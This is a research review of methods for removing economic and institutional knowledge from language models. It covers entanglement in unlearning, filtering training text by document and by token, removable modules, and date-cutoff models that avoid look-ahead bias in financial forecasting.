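Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. They built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement, and every unlearning method they tried did worse on the highly entangled sets. But they varied entanglement by choosing different images, so the highly entangled ones may have been harder to unlearn for other reasons.

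### An experiment that changed the model

Wybitul and colleagues kept the texts and the unlearning methods fixed and changed the model. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on the same English Wikipedia text, with biology as the subject to be forgotten. The models differed in how far training had pushed biology apart from everything else. To do this they used selective gradient masking, which works as follows:

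1. Reserve a small part of each of the model's 16 layers for biology: one of its 32 attention heads, the components that bring in information from other tokens, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. When a training text is about biology, let the whole model predict it, but update only the reserved part.
3. Pick a random tenth of all the other texts. Switch the reserved part off while the model predicts these, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without it.
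4. Train on the remaining nine tenths in the normal way, updating everything.

One model was trained without masking, and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. Developers can also remove a subject by using masking and then deleting the reserved part, but Wybitul and colleagues kept that part and used masking only to vary the entanglement.

Masking separated biology from the retain set, as intended. Their entanglement score fell as the share of masked steps grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%, and two other measures also showed increasing separation. As a control, the group compared the retain set with the adjacent set (medicine, chemistry and earth science), which training had treated alike. Those two sets also separated, but three to four times less. The group suspects this happened because the adjacent articles contain some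 unlabelled biology.

They then unlearned biology from all six models with weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent runs training backwards on biology, concentrating on the tokens the model predicts most confidently, and trains normally on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set, without any biology text, while pushing the parameters as far as possible from where they started. They compared the damage when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about a third.

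| Method | Retain damage in the unmasked model, relative to the most disentangled models | Adjacent damage, same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | same order, with overlapping errors |

The result for weighted gradient ascent is the strongest, because the effect is large and appears on both sets. For RMU, the fourfold difference is between very small numbers, since its retain damage was about a hundredth of that from weight divergence regularization. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the heavily masked ones, although it was still fairly entangled by the measures used. None of the methods trained on adjacent text, so nothing protected medicine or chemistry directly.

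Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their change to the training procedure may have altered properties of the models other than entanglement. For example, masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few known places, which could make it easier to remove even if its representations overlapped with others just as much. Still, this is the best evidence that entanglement is a cause of collateral damage, although it comes from small models and from a subject with its own articles and vocabulary.

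### Facts that share a passage

The way training text arranges two pieces of knowledge may affect how a model entangles them. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught three open models 862 facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove 100 of the facts. Each training passage was a short biography that combined all the facts about one person, so most passages contained both facts to remove and facts to keep.

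They scored each attempt by how fast the unwanted facts disappeared compared with the wanted ones. A score of 0.5 means both disappeared at the same rate, and a higher score means the unlearning was more selective. Across the three models and six ways of unlearning, the scores ran from 0.45 to 0.61, and most were close to 0.5. When they removed everything about 12 people, so that whole passages either went or stayed, every score improved, by 0.02 to 0.13. For the scattered facts, rewriting the training passages so that each sentence held one fact raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14. Separating facts into their own sentences therefore helped at least as much as separating them into different passages.

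In 44 of 48 comparisons, models that had learned each fact from several paraphrases unlearned it at least as selectively as models that had seen only one description. All of these results concern facts added to an already trained model by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for facts learned in pretraining but have not tested this.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied knowledge that appears in several documents. Their test, DUSK, uses five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a career timeline, to describe 120 invented professors. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 of its own. The task is to remove one document. A model retrained without it still contains the facts about the 60 shared professors, because the other four documents include them.

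Under nine unlearning methods, scores on the shared professors fell by 25% to 66% compared with the retrained model. Scores on professors found only in the kept documents fell by 18% to 40%, and scores on general benchmarks fell by 1% to 12%. The absolute sizes of these drops mean little, because Jeung and colleagues ran each method until the score on professors found only in the kept documents fell below a fixed mark, which guaranteed some damage. The relative sizes are more useful. Scores on the shared professors fell most under eight of the methods, and under RMU they fell about as much as scores on professors found only in the kept documents. The unlearned models still scored 24 to 55 on the professors they were meant to forget, compared with 5 for the retrained model.

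If the aim is to remove economics altogether, losing the rule about scarcity is not damage, even though farming news repeats it. But an economics textbook also contains arithmetic, geography and a good deal of history. Other documents contain that knowledge too, and DUSK suggests it would be among the first to be lost.

### Links within the removed subject

Facts within the subject being removed can also be densely connected. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether these connections help facts survive unlearning. They built one network from the characters, places and objects in the Harry Potter novels and another from Wikipedia's articles on US senators between 2000 and 2010, linking names that occur together. The senators' network is closer to institutional knowledge and more densely connected, with about 69 links per name compared with 55 for Harry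 Potter. They gave each question a score that rises with the number of names in it and how close those names are to the centre of the network.

Before unlearning, four models answered questions about better-connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One method, which retrains a model to give generic answers, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs made it negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, for both subjects and all four models. Shah and colleagues conclude that training on generic answers leaves the model's means of recalling a fact intact, while gradient ascent damages the parameters that connected facts share and so affects those facts most.

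They tested this by rewriting questions to name more people or bills. Raising the score this way increased correct answers from 11% to 69% after the generic-answer method, but reduced them from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. A simpler explanation is that extra names are hints, which help a model whose knowledge is mostly intact but may also trigger the suppression in a model that has learned to answer wrongly whenever those names appear. Either way, the finding is evidence against the idea that well-connected knowledge is always harder to remove. A developer could find that, depending on the method, the best-known facts about Congress are the first to leak or the first to be removed.

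### Pushing subjects apart

If entanglement causes damage, reducing it before or during unlearning should help. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term to the unlearning objective that does this. For each text to be forgotten, it pulls together the embeddings of two versions, such as a question and its paraphrase, and pushes them away from the embeddings of retained texts. On a collection of BBC news articles, added to an existing method called SimNPO, it lowered the entanglement score from 92.2 to 11.1. (Their formula leaves out the factor of one half, so their scores are half what the formula above would give.)

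In their most direct test, they first pushed the representations of the material to forget and the material to keep apart, without trying to make the model forget anything, and then ran an unmodified unlearning method. On questions about invented authors, the combined score for forgetting and retention rose from 0.734 to 0.771 for one method and from 0.654 to 0.704 for another, compared with runs of equal length that skipped the separation. This is further evidence that overlapping representations cause the damage to other subjects.

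Lower entanglement did not always reduce collateral damage. When Tang and Khanna added the term to SimNPO, the retained-knowledge score on the BBC news fell from 0.478 to 0.424, and the overall gain came from stronger forgetting. The term improved retention only when they made four removal requests in a row. Retained knowledge then fell by 3% with the term and 37% without it, though the later requests also removed less.

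The term improved all five methods tested on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, which a model learns in pretraining. The best combination scored 0.674, about the same as plain RMU at 0.677, but RMU kept more general knowledge, scoring about five points higher on MMLU. The benefit therefore extends beyond invented authors and news, but on cybersecurity the term only brought other methods up to the level of an existing one. At full strength, it also made answers to questions about the forgotten material degenerate into repetition.

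The amount of damage depends on the retained text as well as on entanglement, so a better choice of text can reduce damage without any change to the starting model. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed facts about topics such as the 1986 Challenger disaster. When they trained with an older set of questions, five of six unlearned models could no longer identify the first repeated letter in the word "Challenger". They then used retained questions that varied in how closely they related to the disaster, including some that used the same words in other senses. With a simple gradient method, this raised accuracy on retained questions from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model. NPO, another common method, removed far more of the target knowledge with the new questions but preserved no more of the other knowledge.

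For economics, such a set would need chemical bonds, a shared bedroom and an interest in birds.

### What this predicts for economic knowledge

Economic and institutional knowledge appears in passages about nearly every other subject. A biography mentions a salary, a history of a canal explains who paid for it, and an article on a disease may discuss insurance. If the results on shared passages about invented people also hold for pretraining, removing this knowledge should cause high collateral damage, probably more than removing biology. This prediction is inferred from other subjects, and it is stronger for some kinds of economic knowledge than for others.

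Removing knowledge of a takeover puts facts about the companies' products and history at risk, because reports of takeovers usually describe those too. It is less clear how much damage removing general rules would do. Ordinary text mixes them with other knowledge, but it also states them in many different ways, and varied wording made unlearning more selective in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Removing the assumptions in everyday language seems likely to do the most damage, because almost every passage that contains them also contains other knowledge. Some attempts to unlearn economics textbooks and papers did modest damage, which is consistent with this because they targeted the part of the subject found in specialist documents.

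None of these studies measured how entangled economic knowledge is with other subjects, and no published measurement has turned up. Repeating the biology experiment with economics would be a start, but the score could easily be misleading. Wybitul and colleagues averaged each passage into one embedding and assigned the whole passage to either the forget set or the retain set. Economics articles might form a cluster far from the rest and get a low entanglement score, even if thousands of articles about football clubs and hospitals in the retain set contained much of the same knowledge.

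A more informative test would take sentences about payment from recipes, match reports and histories, and compare how the model represents them with how it represents other sentences from the same texts. If the payment sentences grouped together, a method might be able to remove what they have in common. If each was grouped with the text it came from, removing knowledge of payment would probably damage knowledge of cookery and football too.

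## Can this knowledge be filtered out of training text, and at what cost?

Unlearning has to separate economic knowledge from everything else inside a finished model, while filtering separates it earlier, in the training text. Filtering requires finding the economic passages among billions of pages and losing whatever else is removed with them. Nobody appears to have trained a language model on text with economics and institutions filtered out by subject, though some groups have filtered by date. Researchers have measured how much economic text the web contains, but the evidence on what filtering does to a model comes mostly from biology, medicine and the Spanish language, and applying it to economics is an inference.

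### How much text would have to go

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned-up web pages into 24 topics. They had large language models label a sample of pages, then trained a small model to predict the labels and ran it over the rest. On pages where the largest model was confident, the small one agreed with it 93.5% of the time. Five of the topics consist largely of economic and institutional text. The table gives each one's percentage of all the text and of the text that two widely used quality filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, would keep.

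| Topic | All pages | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Crime and law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Transportation | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Industry | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 22.9 | 18.5 | 24.2 |

Most filtering experiments have removed far less text than removing the five economic topics would. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text that Shilov and colleagues used, and O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list removed 8.42% of documents. The closest in size is Rathi and Radford's experiment on medicine, where a document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, slightly less than the five economic topics would take up. Their training text had passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, which more than doubles the share of health pages.

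The total of 23% is too high in some ways and too low in others. It includes politics pages about protests and social issues, and presumably plenty of car reviews from the transportation pages. But it misses relevant material, because each page is labeled only with its most prominent topic. Wettig and colleagues put renting and real estate under home and hobbies, and jobs under education. They also sorted the same pages by format, and product pages alone made up 11.5% of the text. Format was nearly independent of topic, so prices and terms of sale must appear under most of the 24 topics. A count of pages by main topic can't measure knowledge spread this widely.

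Labelling trillions of tokens is affordable. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) is a 24-trillion-token collection in which a model with only half a billion parameters labelled every document by topic, format, complexity and quality. A developer could drop every page about finance with a simple database query.

Wettig and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how models perform with less business text. They trained 512 tiny models on random mixes of topics and used the results to predict which mix would do best on two tests, MMLU and HellaSwag (which asks for a sensible continuation of an everyday scene). The predicted mix had less than half as much finance and business text as the original and about six times as much science. A larger model trained on it, with over a billion parameters, averaged 53.7 on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6 for the original mix. A model can apparently do without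 half of the business text, though the extra science probably explains the gain. The new mix also contained slightly more politics and law than the original.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues filtered training text to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They built a keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the unwanted subject. They then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, leaving 6,178, such as "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly". The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, while milder versions used a classifier to restore some of those documents. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to training compute.

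The group trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, and tried different filters in the two stages. The table gives scores in per cent. The first biology test is multiple choice and leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model scores each answer separately without seeing the list of options. Random guessing would score 25% on both. PIQA tests physical common sense, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

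| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
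| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

Filtering did little harm to general ability. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and HellaSwag scores hardly changed. LAMBADA scores rose by up to 7 points, but removing virology text is unlikely to make a model better at finishing passages. The gain probably reflects variation between training runs, which could also explain the drop in MMLU scores.

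The filtered models scored at about chance when the options were hidden, but about 10 points above chance when the options were shown, presumably because they could rule out bad answers. Ruling out answers may be even easier on economics questions, since common sense about what people want helps a lot with supply and demand.

The filters also removed a good deal of harmless text. One deleted news report, on oil prices and OPEC's production plans, mentioned the Omicron variant of Covid. The classifier had confirmed the deletion, even though its training data included economics textbooks as examples of text to keep. O'Brien and colleagues report that discussion of the pandemic's economic and social effects often caused such mistakes.

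On a test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted documents (its recall), and 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted (its precision). Its precision in actual use must have been lower, because over a third of the test documents were about the unwanted subject, a far higher share than on the web. The group's mildest filter allows a rough estimate. It removed only documents that the keyword list flagged and the classifier rated more likely than not to be unwanted, which made up 0.94% of all documents. If the classifier was right, only about 11% of the documents the keyword list removed were unwanted.

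### How much slips through

A crude filter of this kind works for a small subject because deleting eight harmless documents for every harmful one still costs only a small part of the collection. For a collection of N tokens, of which a share s is about the unwanted subject, a filter with recall r and precision p gives

unwanted text that slips through = N × s × (1 − r)

good text lost = N × s × r × (1 − p) ÷ p.

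The table applies this to 500 billion tokens. The figures for the concentrated subject are close to those of the weapons-related biology filter. The diffuse subject's share is 20%, roughly that of the five economic topics, and its recall and precision are assumptions.

| | Concentrated subject | Diffuse subject, moderate filter | Diffuse subject, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text | 1% | 20% | 20% |
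| Recall | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| Precision | 11% | 60% | 40% |
| Unwanted text that slips through | 0.1 billion tokens | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| Good text lost | 40 billion tokens | 53 billion | 147 billion |
| Share of the good text lost | 8% | 13% | 37% |

The moderate filter lets through 200 times as much unwanted text as the filter for the concentrated subject. The strict filter still lets through 2 billion tokens and removes more than a third of the good text. For comparison, Shilov and colleagues' small filtered models matched an unfiltered one after further training on fewer than 100 million tokens of biology. To let through only 100 million tokens here, a filter would need a recall of 99.9%. A precision of 11% is impossible here because the filter would have to remove more text than the collection contains.

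The developer also has to replace the text that the filter removes. The moderate filter leaves 367 billion tokens, so training for the full 500 billion would mean repeating more than a third of them. O'Brien and colleagues also repeated some text when training their filtered models, but much less.

The estimate treats every token as either economic or not, and every document as a unit. A recipe that mentions the price of saffron must therefore be kept or removed whole. Keeping it leaves economic content in the collection that the table doesn't count, while removing it also discards the cooking instructions.

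### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents works poorly for a subject that is spread across many of them. In Rathi and Radford's collection, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens at all. Among the documents that their document classifier flagged as medical, only half the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves short medical passages in the documents it keeps. GPT-2 learned its French from similarly short passages, in documents that a filter for French documents would not have removed.

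Token filtering needs a label for every token, which nobody could write by hand. Rathi and Radford produced the labels for medicine as follows:

1. Take a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable theme.
2. Have language models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones. About 600 passed the checks.
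3. Mark a token as medical if at least two of these features respond to it unusually strongly.
4. Extend the mark to neighbouring tokens that trigger at least one medical feature, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".
5. Train a small, cheap classifier on the marked text, and run it over the whole training collection.

They then either masked the marked tokens, leaving them visible to the model, or removed them.

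Rathi and Radford measured the effect with a version of the compute ratio, for which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give a formula. Let L(s) be an ordinary model's loss on a subject after s steps of training, and L⁻¹(ℓ) the number of steps it took to bring the loss down to ℓ. Then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(final loss of the altered model) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model).

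Ideally, the compute ratio is 1 on everything the model should keep and 0 on what it should lose. Rathi and Radford use the inverse of this ratio, a slowdown, and calculate it from models of several sizes. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical papers, a compute ratio of about 1/7,000. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30 times.

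The differences in loss are smaller than these numbers suggest, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, often roughly in proportion to compute raised to a small negative power. If the power were −0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher than the ordinary model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% higher, which is still a large gap between the two methods.

The models' answers confirm that they lacked most medical knowledge. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with masked tokens blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences, the humanities or the social sciences.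 When Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters that raised the loss on medicine equally, the token filter always harmed performance in biology less.

Filtering also became more effective as models grew, with the slowdown increasing from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters for both token and document filtering. Roland and colleagues found the same for document filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that most of what a small model learns about any subject is general language, which it can also learn from other text, while a larger model learns more that is specific to the subject and can't be learned elsewhere. The same may be true of economics, in which case experiments on small models would understate how well filtering works on larger ones.

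### When the labels are wrong

Filtering depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with about 11% of the labels it was supposed to reproduce. When they flipped some of its labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most damage.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively. Rathi and Radford tested cut-offs that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. The stricter filters removed nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest, and larger models could relearn general abilities from what was left. At any given model size, however, a stricter filter made the model worse at everything. Removing half the tokens is therefore practical only for a developer who can afford a larger model to compensate.

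Two other findings are encouraging for filtering economics. A classifier can learn to label tokens from examples in which every token has the label of its document or sentence, and it filters only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. A developer could therefore start from existing topic labels such as "finance and business". The token classifiers also improved on weak labels, while the document classifiers did not. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start, so filtering only the final, high-quality stage to save effort would be a poor choice.

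The developer still has to decide what counts as part of the subject being removed. Rathi and Radford counted the pharmaceutical industry as medicine but left out healthcare policy and public health. A filter for economics would need many more decisions like these, such as whether a mention of "my landlord" or "the last bus" counts as economics.

In the sentence "She paid the ferryman two coins and crossed the river," a token filter could remove "paid" and "two coins" and keep the rest, while a document filter would have to keep or delete the whole story. This is the main argument for token filtering in economics. But the remaining text still shows a woman doing something to a ferryman before crossing a river. After thousands of such stories, a model could learn that people hand something over before they get a service. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier would miss text that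 improves a model's ability in a subject without being about it. Missing such text evidently did not matter much for medicine, but it would matter more for payment and ownership, because they affect what people do in the surrounding sentences.

Another weakness of masking here is that the model still reads "paid" and "two coins" and uses them to predict that the woman crosses, so training still encourages it to represent what payment means. Masking was less effective than removal for medical knowledge. Removal keeps the model from reading these words but leaves gaps in a large share of ordinary sentences, and nobody has measured how gaps this common affect a model's language.

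### Removable modules

A developer can let the model learn unwanted material in a part that is easy to switch off, instead of filtering it out of the training text. In Roland and colleagues' version, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), each layer has a main module that is always on and a small extra module for each specialist subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, it uses the main module and the virology module. Training on this text always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time (half, in their main experiment). Training on general text always updates the main part of the model. It also occasionally switches on an extra module at random, so that the model works equally well with or without one. To remove virology after training, the developer switches off its module.

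Researchers tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters, using 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM removed unwanted abilities and kept the others about as well as training separate models on filtered text. Training five filtered models, each with a different set of subjects, took five times as much compute as using GRAM. A developer could in principle use GRAM to offer one version of a model with knowledge of economics and another without it.

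Roland and colleagues' experiment on children's stories is closer to the problem of diffuse knowledge. They chose four of 48 story topics as removable, including alien encounters and deadlines. On general stories, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.94 and filtering 0.96. On the removable topics that a model was meant to keep, the averages were 0.95 and 0.96. But removal was weak, since models meant to lack deadline stories still had ratios on them of 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. The filtered model had never seen a story labelled as being about a deadline, yet it could predict one as well as an ordinary model could after 65% of its training. The models had only 26 million parameters, which may partly explain this result. The other 44 topics may also teach most of what a deadline story contains, and other text is likely to teach economic assumptions in the same way.

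The strongest argument for modules is that they tolerate missing labels. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A filter treats unlabelled virology as general text, and the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, all modules are active on unlabelled text. Once the labelled examples have made one module good at virology, most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology seems to go into that module.

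Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with selective gradient masking. They trained models on English and Spanish children's stories, then deleted the reserved part of each model to try to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage, which is the second number divided by the first, was 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, and in the largest, with 64 million parameters, it stayed below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

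If economics leaked at 1%, the 20 billion tokens that the moderate filter misses in the example above would teach a model only as much as 200 million. That would be a large improvement, but Spanish is an unusually easy case because it has its own vocabulary and grammar, so a model is likely to process it separately. GRAM's ratio of 0.60 is probably a better guide because it comes from specialist subjects written mostly in English.

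On English Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues compared gradient masking with two filters. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Gradient masking made the model worse at biology than either filter did, while its loss on the neighbouring subjects fell between those of the two filtered models. So it kept some of the chemistry and medicine that the strict filter removed, and learned less biology from them than the weakly filtered model did. But gradient masking also reduced general ability, by as much as training with 5% to 6% less compute would. The filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one on history, culture and geography, because they trained on more text about those subjects in place of the biology.

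The size of the reserved part would be a problem for economics. Shilov and colleagues reserved only a few per cent of each layer for biology, but a subject that makes up a fifth of the text would need much more. The arithmetic, geography and ordinary prose in the economics text would also mainly train the part that the developer later deletes. Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the unwanted abilities overlap substantially with the wanted ones.

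### Does filtering only suit precise knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. They suggest that it cannot reliably prevent general tendencies such as toxicity, because a model can be rude without precise knowledge. Two other groups had filtered toxic or harmful text out of pretraining data, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered ones.

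Economic and institutional knowledge fits this description only in part. The date of a takeover is precise and appears in few documents. The rule that scarcity raises prices is fairly precise but appears in a great many documents. The assumption that a debtor has to pay is imprecise and common, but it is still knowledge rather than a tendency.

The experiments on other subjects suggest that the hypothesis is too strict. Filtering out medicine worked even though more than three quarters of Rathi and Radford's documents contained some of it, rather than a small subset. Spanish is a general skill rather than precise knowledge, yet a perfect filter removes it. But when even a small share of the Spanish got past the filter, Shilov and colleagues' filtered models quickly became better at it.

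In the children's stories, by contrast, removing the deadline stories left the models fairly good at predicting them, even though every story had a topic label. Filtering seems to work better the less a model can learn about the subject from the remaining text. Models could learn very little about Spanish and medicine that way, but a lot about deadlines. Filtering works better on knowledge that is precise or appears in few documents, because a model is unlikely to learn it from other text.

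By this standard, filtering should work well for particular facts if the filter finds every report of them. Token filtering also has a reasonable chance of removing the general rules, because much of economics has its own vocabulary, as medicine does. A classifier that recognises "bondholder", "tariff" and "marginal cost" would remove most of the explicit teaching. A large model trained on the filtered text might well show a slowdown of hundreds or thousands of times on economics papers, with slight damage to accounting and business history. It would probably still predict that people complain when bread prices rise, because novels and forum posts describe those complaints in ordinary words.

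Neither document filtering nor token filtering seems workable for removing the economic and institutional assumptions in everyday language. A filter would have to remove "owe", "buy", "borrow" and "hire", and many uses of "his" and "hers", since ownership is also an institution. The remaining stories would still convey ownership through behavior, such as characters knocking before they enter other people's houses.

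## What have attempts to remove knowledge of later economic events shown?

Filtering training text by date requires only a reliable timestamp, whereas filtering by subject requires judging every passage. Finance researchers have a practical reason to filter by date. If they test whether a language model can forecast share prices using headlines from 2020, a model trained on text up to 2023 may remember what the shares did next, so a good score could come from memory alone. They call this look-ahead bias. To avoid it, they have tried limiting the training text, adjusting the output of a finished model, and telling a model to ignore later events. These are direct tests of removing economic knowledge, although they target only what happened after a chosen date.

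### Detecting remembered outcomes

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, built a test for the bias on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta whose training text ends in December 2023. They give the model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure of recall is the probability that it commits to a direction:

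recall = P(up) + P(down).

The prompt contains no news, so any confident prediction must come from training. On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, its ticker and the date, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up".

Across the days matched to 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, recall was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases and close to zero in 42%. For dates in 2024, after the training text ends, recall never rose above 0.0001. It also depended on the subject, exceeding 0.5 in only 2.1% of cases when Gao and colleagues asked about companies' investment spending in a given quarter.

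To find out whether memory improves the forecasts, they had the model rate each headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price, and fitted

next-day return = a × rating + b × recall + c × (rating × recall),

plus terms for each company and date. If c is positive, the ratings work better where the model remembers more. A one-step better rating went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher where recall was zero, and 0.30 points higher where it was complete.

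Gao and colleagues take the lack of a statistically significant effect on headlines from 2024 as confirmation. But recall was almost zero throughout that year, so the regression was unlikely to detect an effect. The sudden drop in recall at the cutoff is better evidence.

High recall does not mean the model is right. A confident "up" was associated with a return only 0.26 points higher than an "unknown", while daily returns in the sample had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If the model had remembered each day's direction, the difference would have been much larger, so many of its confident answers were probably guesses.

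### Training only on text up to a date

The most thorough way to keep later events out of a model is to train a new one only on text that existed at the time. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for every year from 1999 to 2024 with two small designs. ChronoGPT, with 124 million parameters, predicts the next token. ChronoBERT, with 149 million, fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so it suits classifying text but not writing it. The group had only 7 billion tokens of dated text from before 2000, so they trained ChronoBERT on it about 70 times over and ChronoGPT about three times. They then updated both models year by year with another 65 billion tokens.

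To test the cutoffs, each version of ChronoBERT filled in the president's name in a sentence about the inauguration after a given election. No version filled in a president first elected after its cutoff. This is weak evidence that the 1999 version had no later knowledge, because it filled in "Roosevelt" for 1992, when Clinton won. It might have failed on later presidents even if its training data had included some later text.

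The same group ran a better check on larger chat versions of ChronoGPT. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that these versions correctly completed 76 of 80 sentences about major events before their cutoffs and none of 76 about later events. For example, versions trained on text up to 2001 or earlier could not complete a sentence about the Enron scandal, but the 2002 version could.

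Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every year from 2013 to 2024. Each model learned from about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, which the group sorted by the date a web crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain information about later events. To check the cutoffs, the group measured each model's perplexity on news headlines about listed companies and found that it rose steadily after the model's cutoff year.

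Fine-tuning can also introduce later knowledge, because most collections of instructions and answers are recent. Yan and colleagues had a language model write new instructions and answers from each year's documents, using only words from the source document and a fixed list of function words. GPT-4.1 screened existing collections for He and colleagues, who kept only the exchanges that it labelled, with full confidence, as possible before 2000.

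### Missing knowledge or missing text?

A model with an early cutoff may do worse because it lacks later facts, or because it had less or poorer text to learn from. DatedGPT helps separate these explanations because every version is the same size and was trained on about the same amount of text. The table compares the oldest and newest versions with two ordinary models of similar size. Scores are percentages, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

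| Model | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT 2013 | 67.2 | 34.6 | 48.8 | 69.8 | 25.1 |
| DatedGPT 2024 | 71.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 71.3 | 25.8 |
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 29.2 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 66.4 | 35.5 | 60.8 | 74.8 | 25.0 |

The 2013 version scored 1.5 to 5.8 points lower than the 2024 version on the first four tests. Missing facts are unlikely to explain the gap, because school science and everyday scenes do not depend on what has happened since 2013. Later web pages may explain things better, or may include the test questions, which researchers published between 2018 and 2020. MMLU is not useful for comparing the versions because all four models scored at about chance.

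A cutoff also removes later text about science, sport and every other subject. If losing all of that does this little harm, losing only the later economic facts should do even less.

ChronoBERT's results support the same conclusion. On GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, the 1999 version scored 84.7 and the 2024 version 85.5. BERT, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 84.5, and Llama 3.1, with more than 50 times as many parameters, scored 86.3. But each model is trained on examples of the GLUE tasks before it is tested, so GLUE measures language skill more than knowledge.

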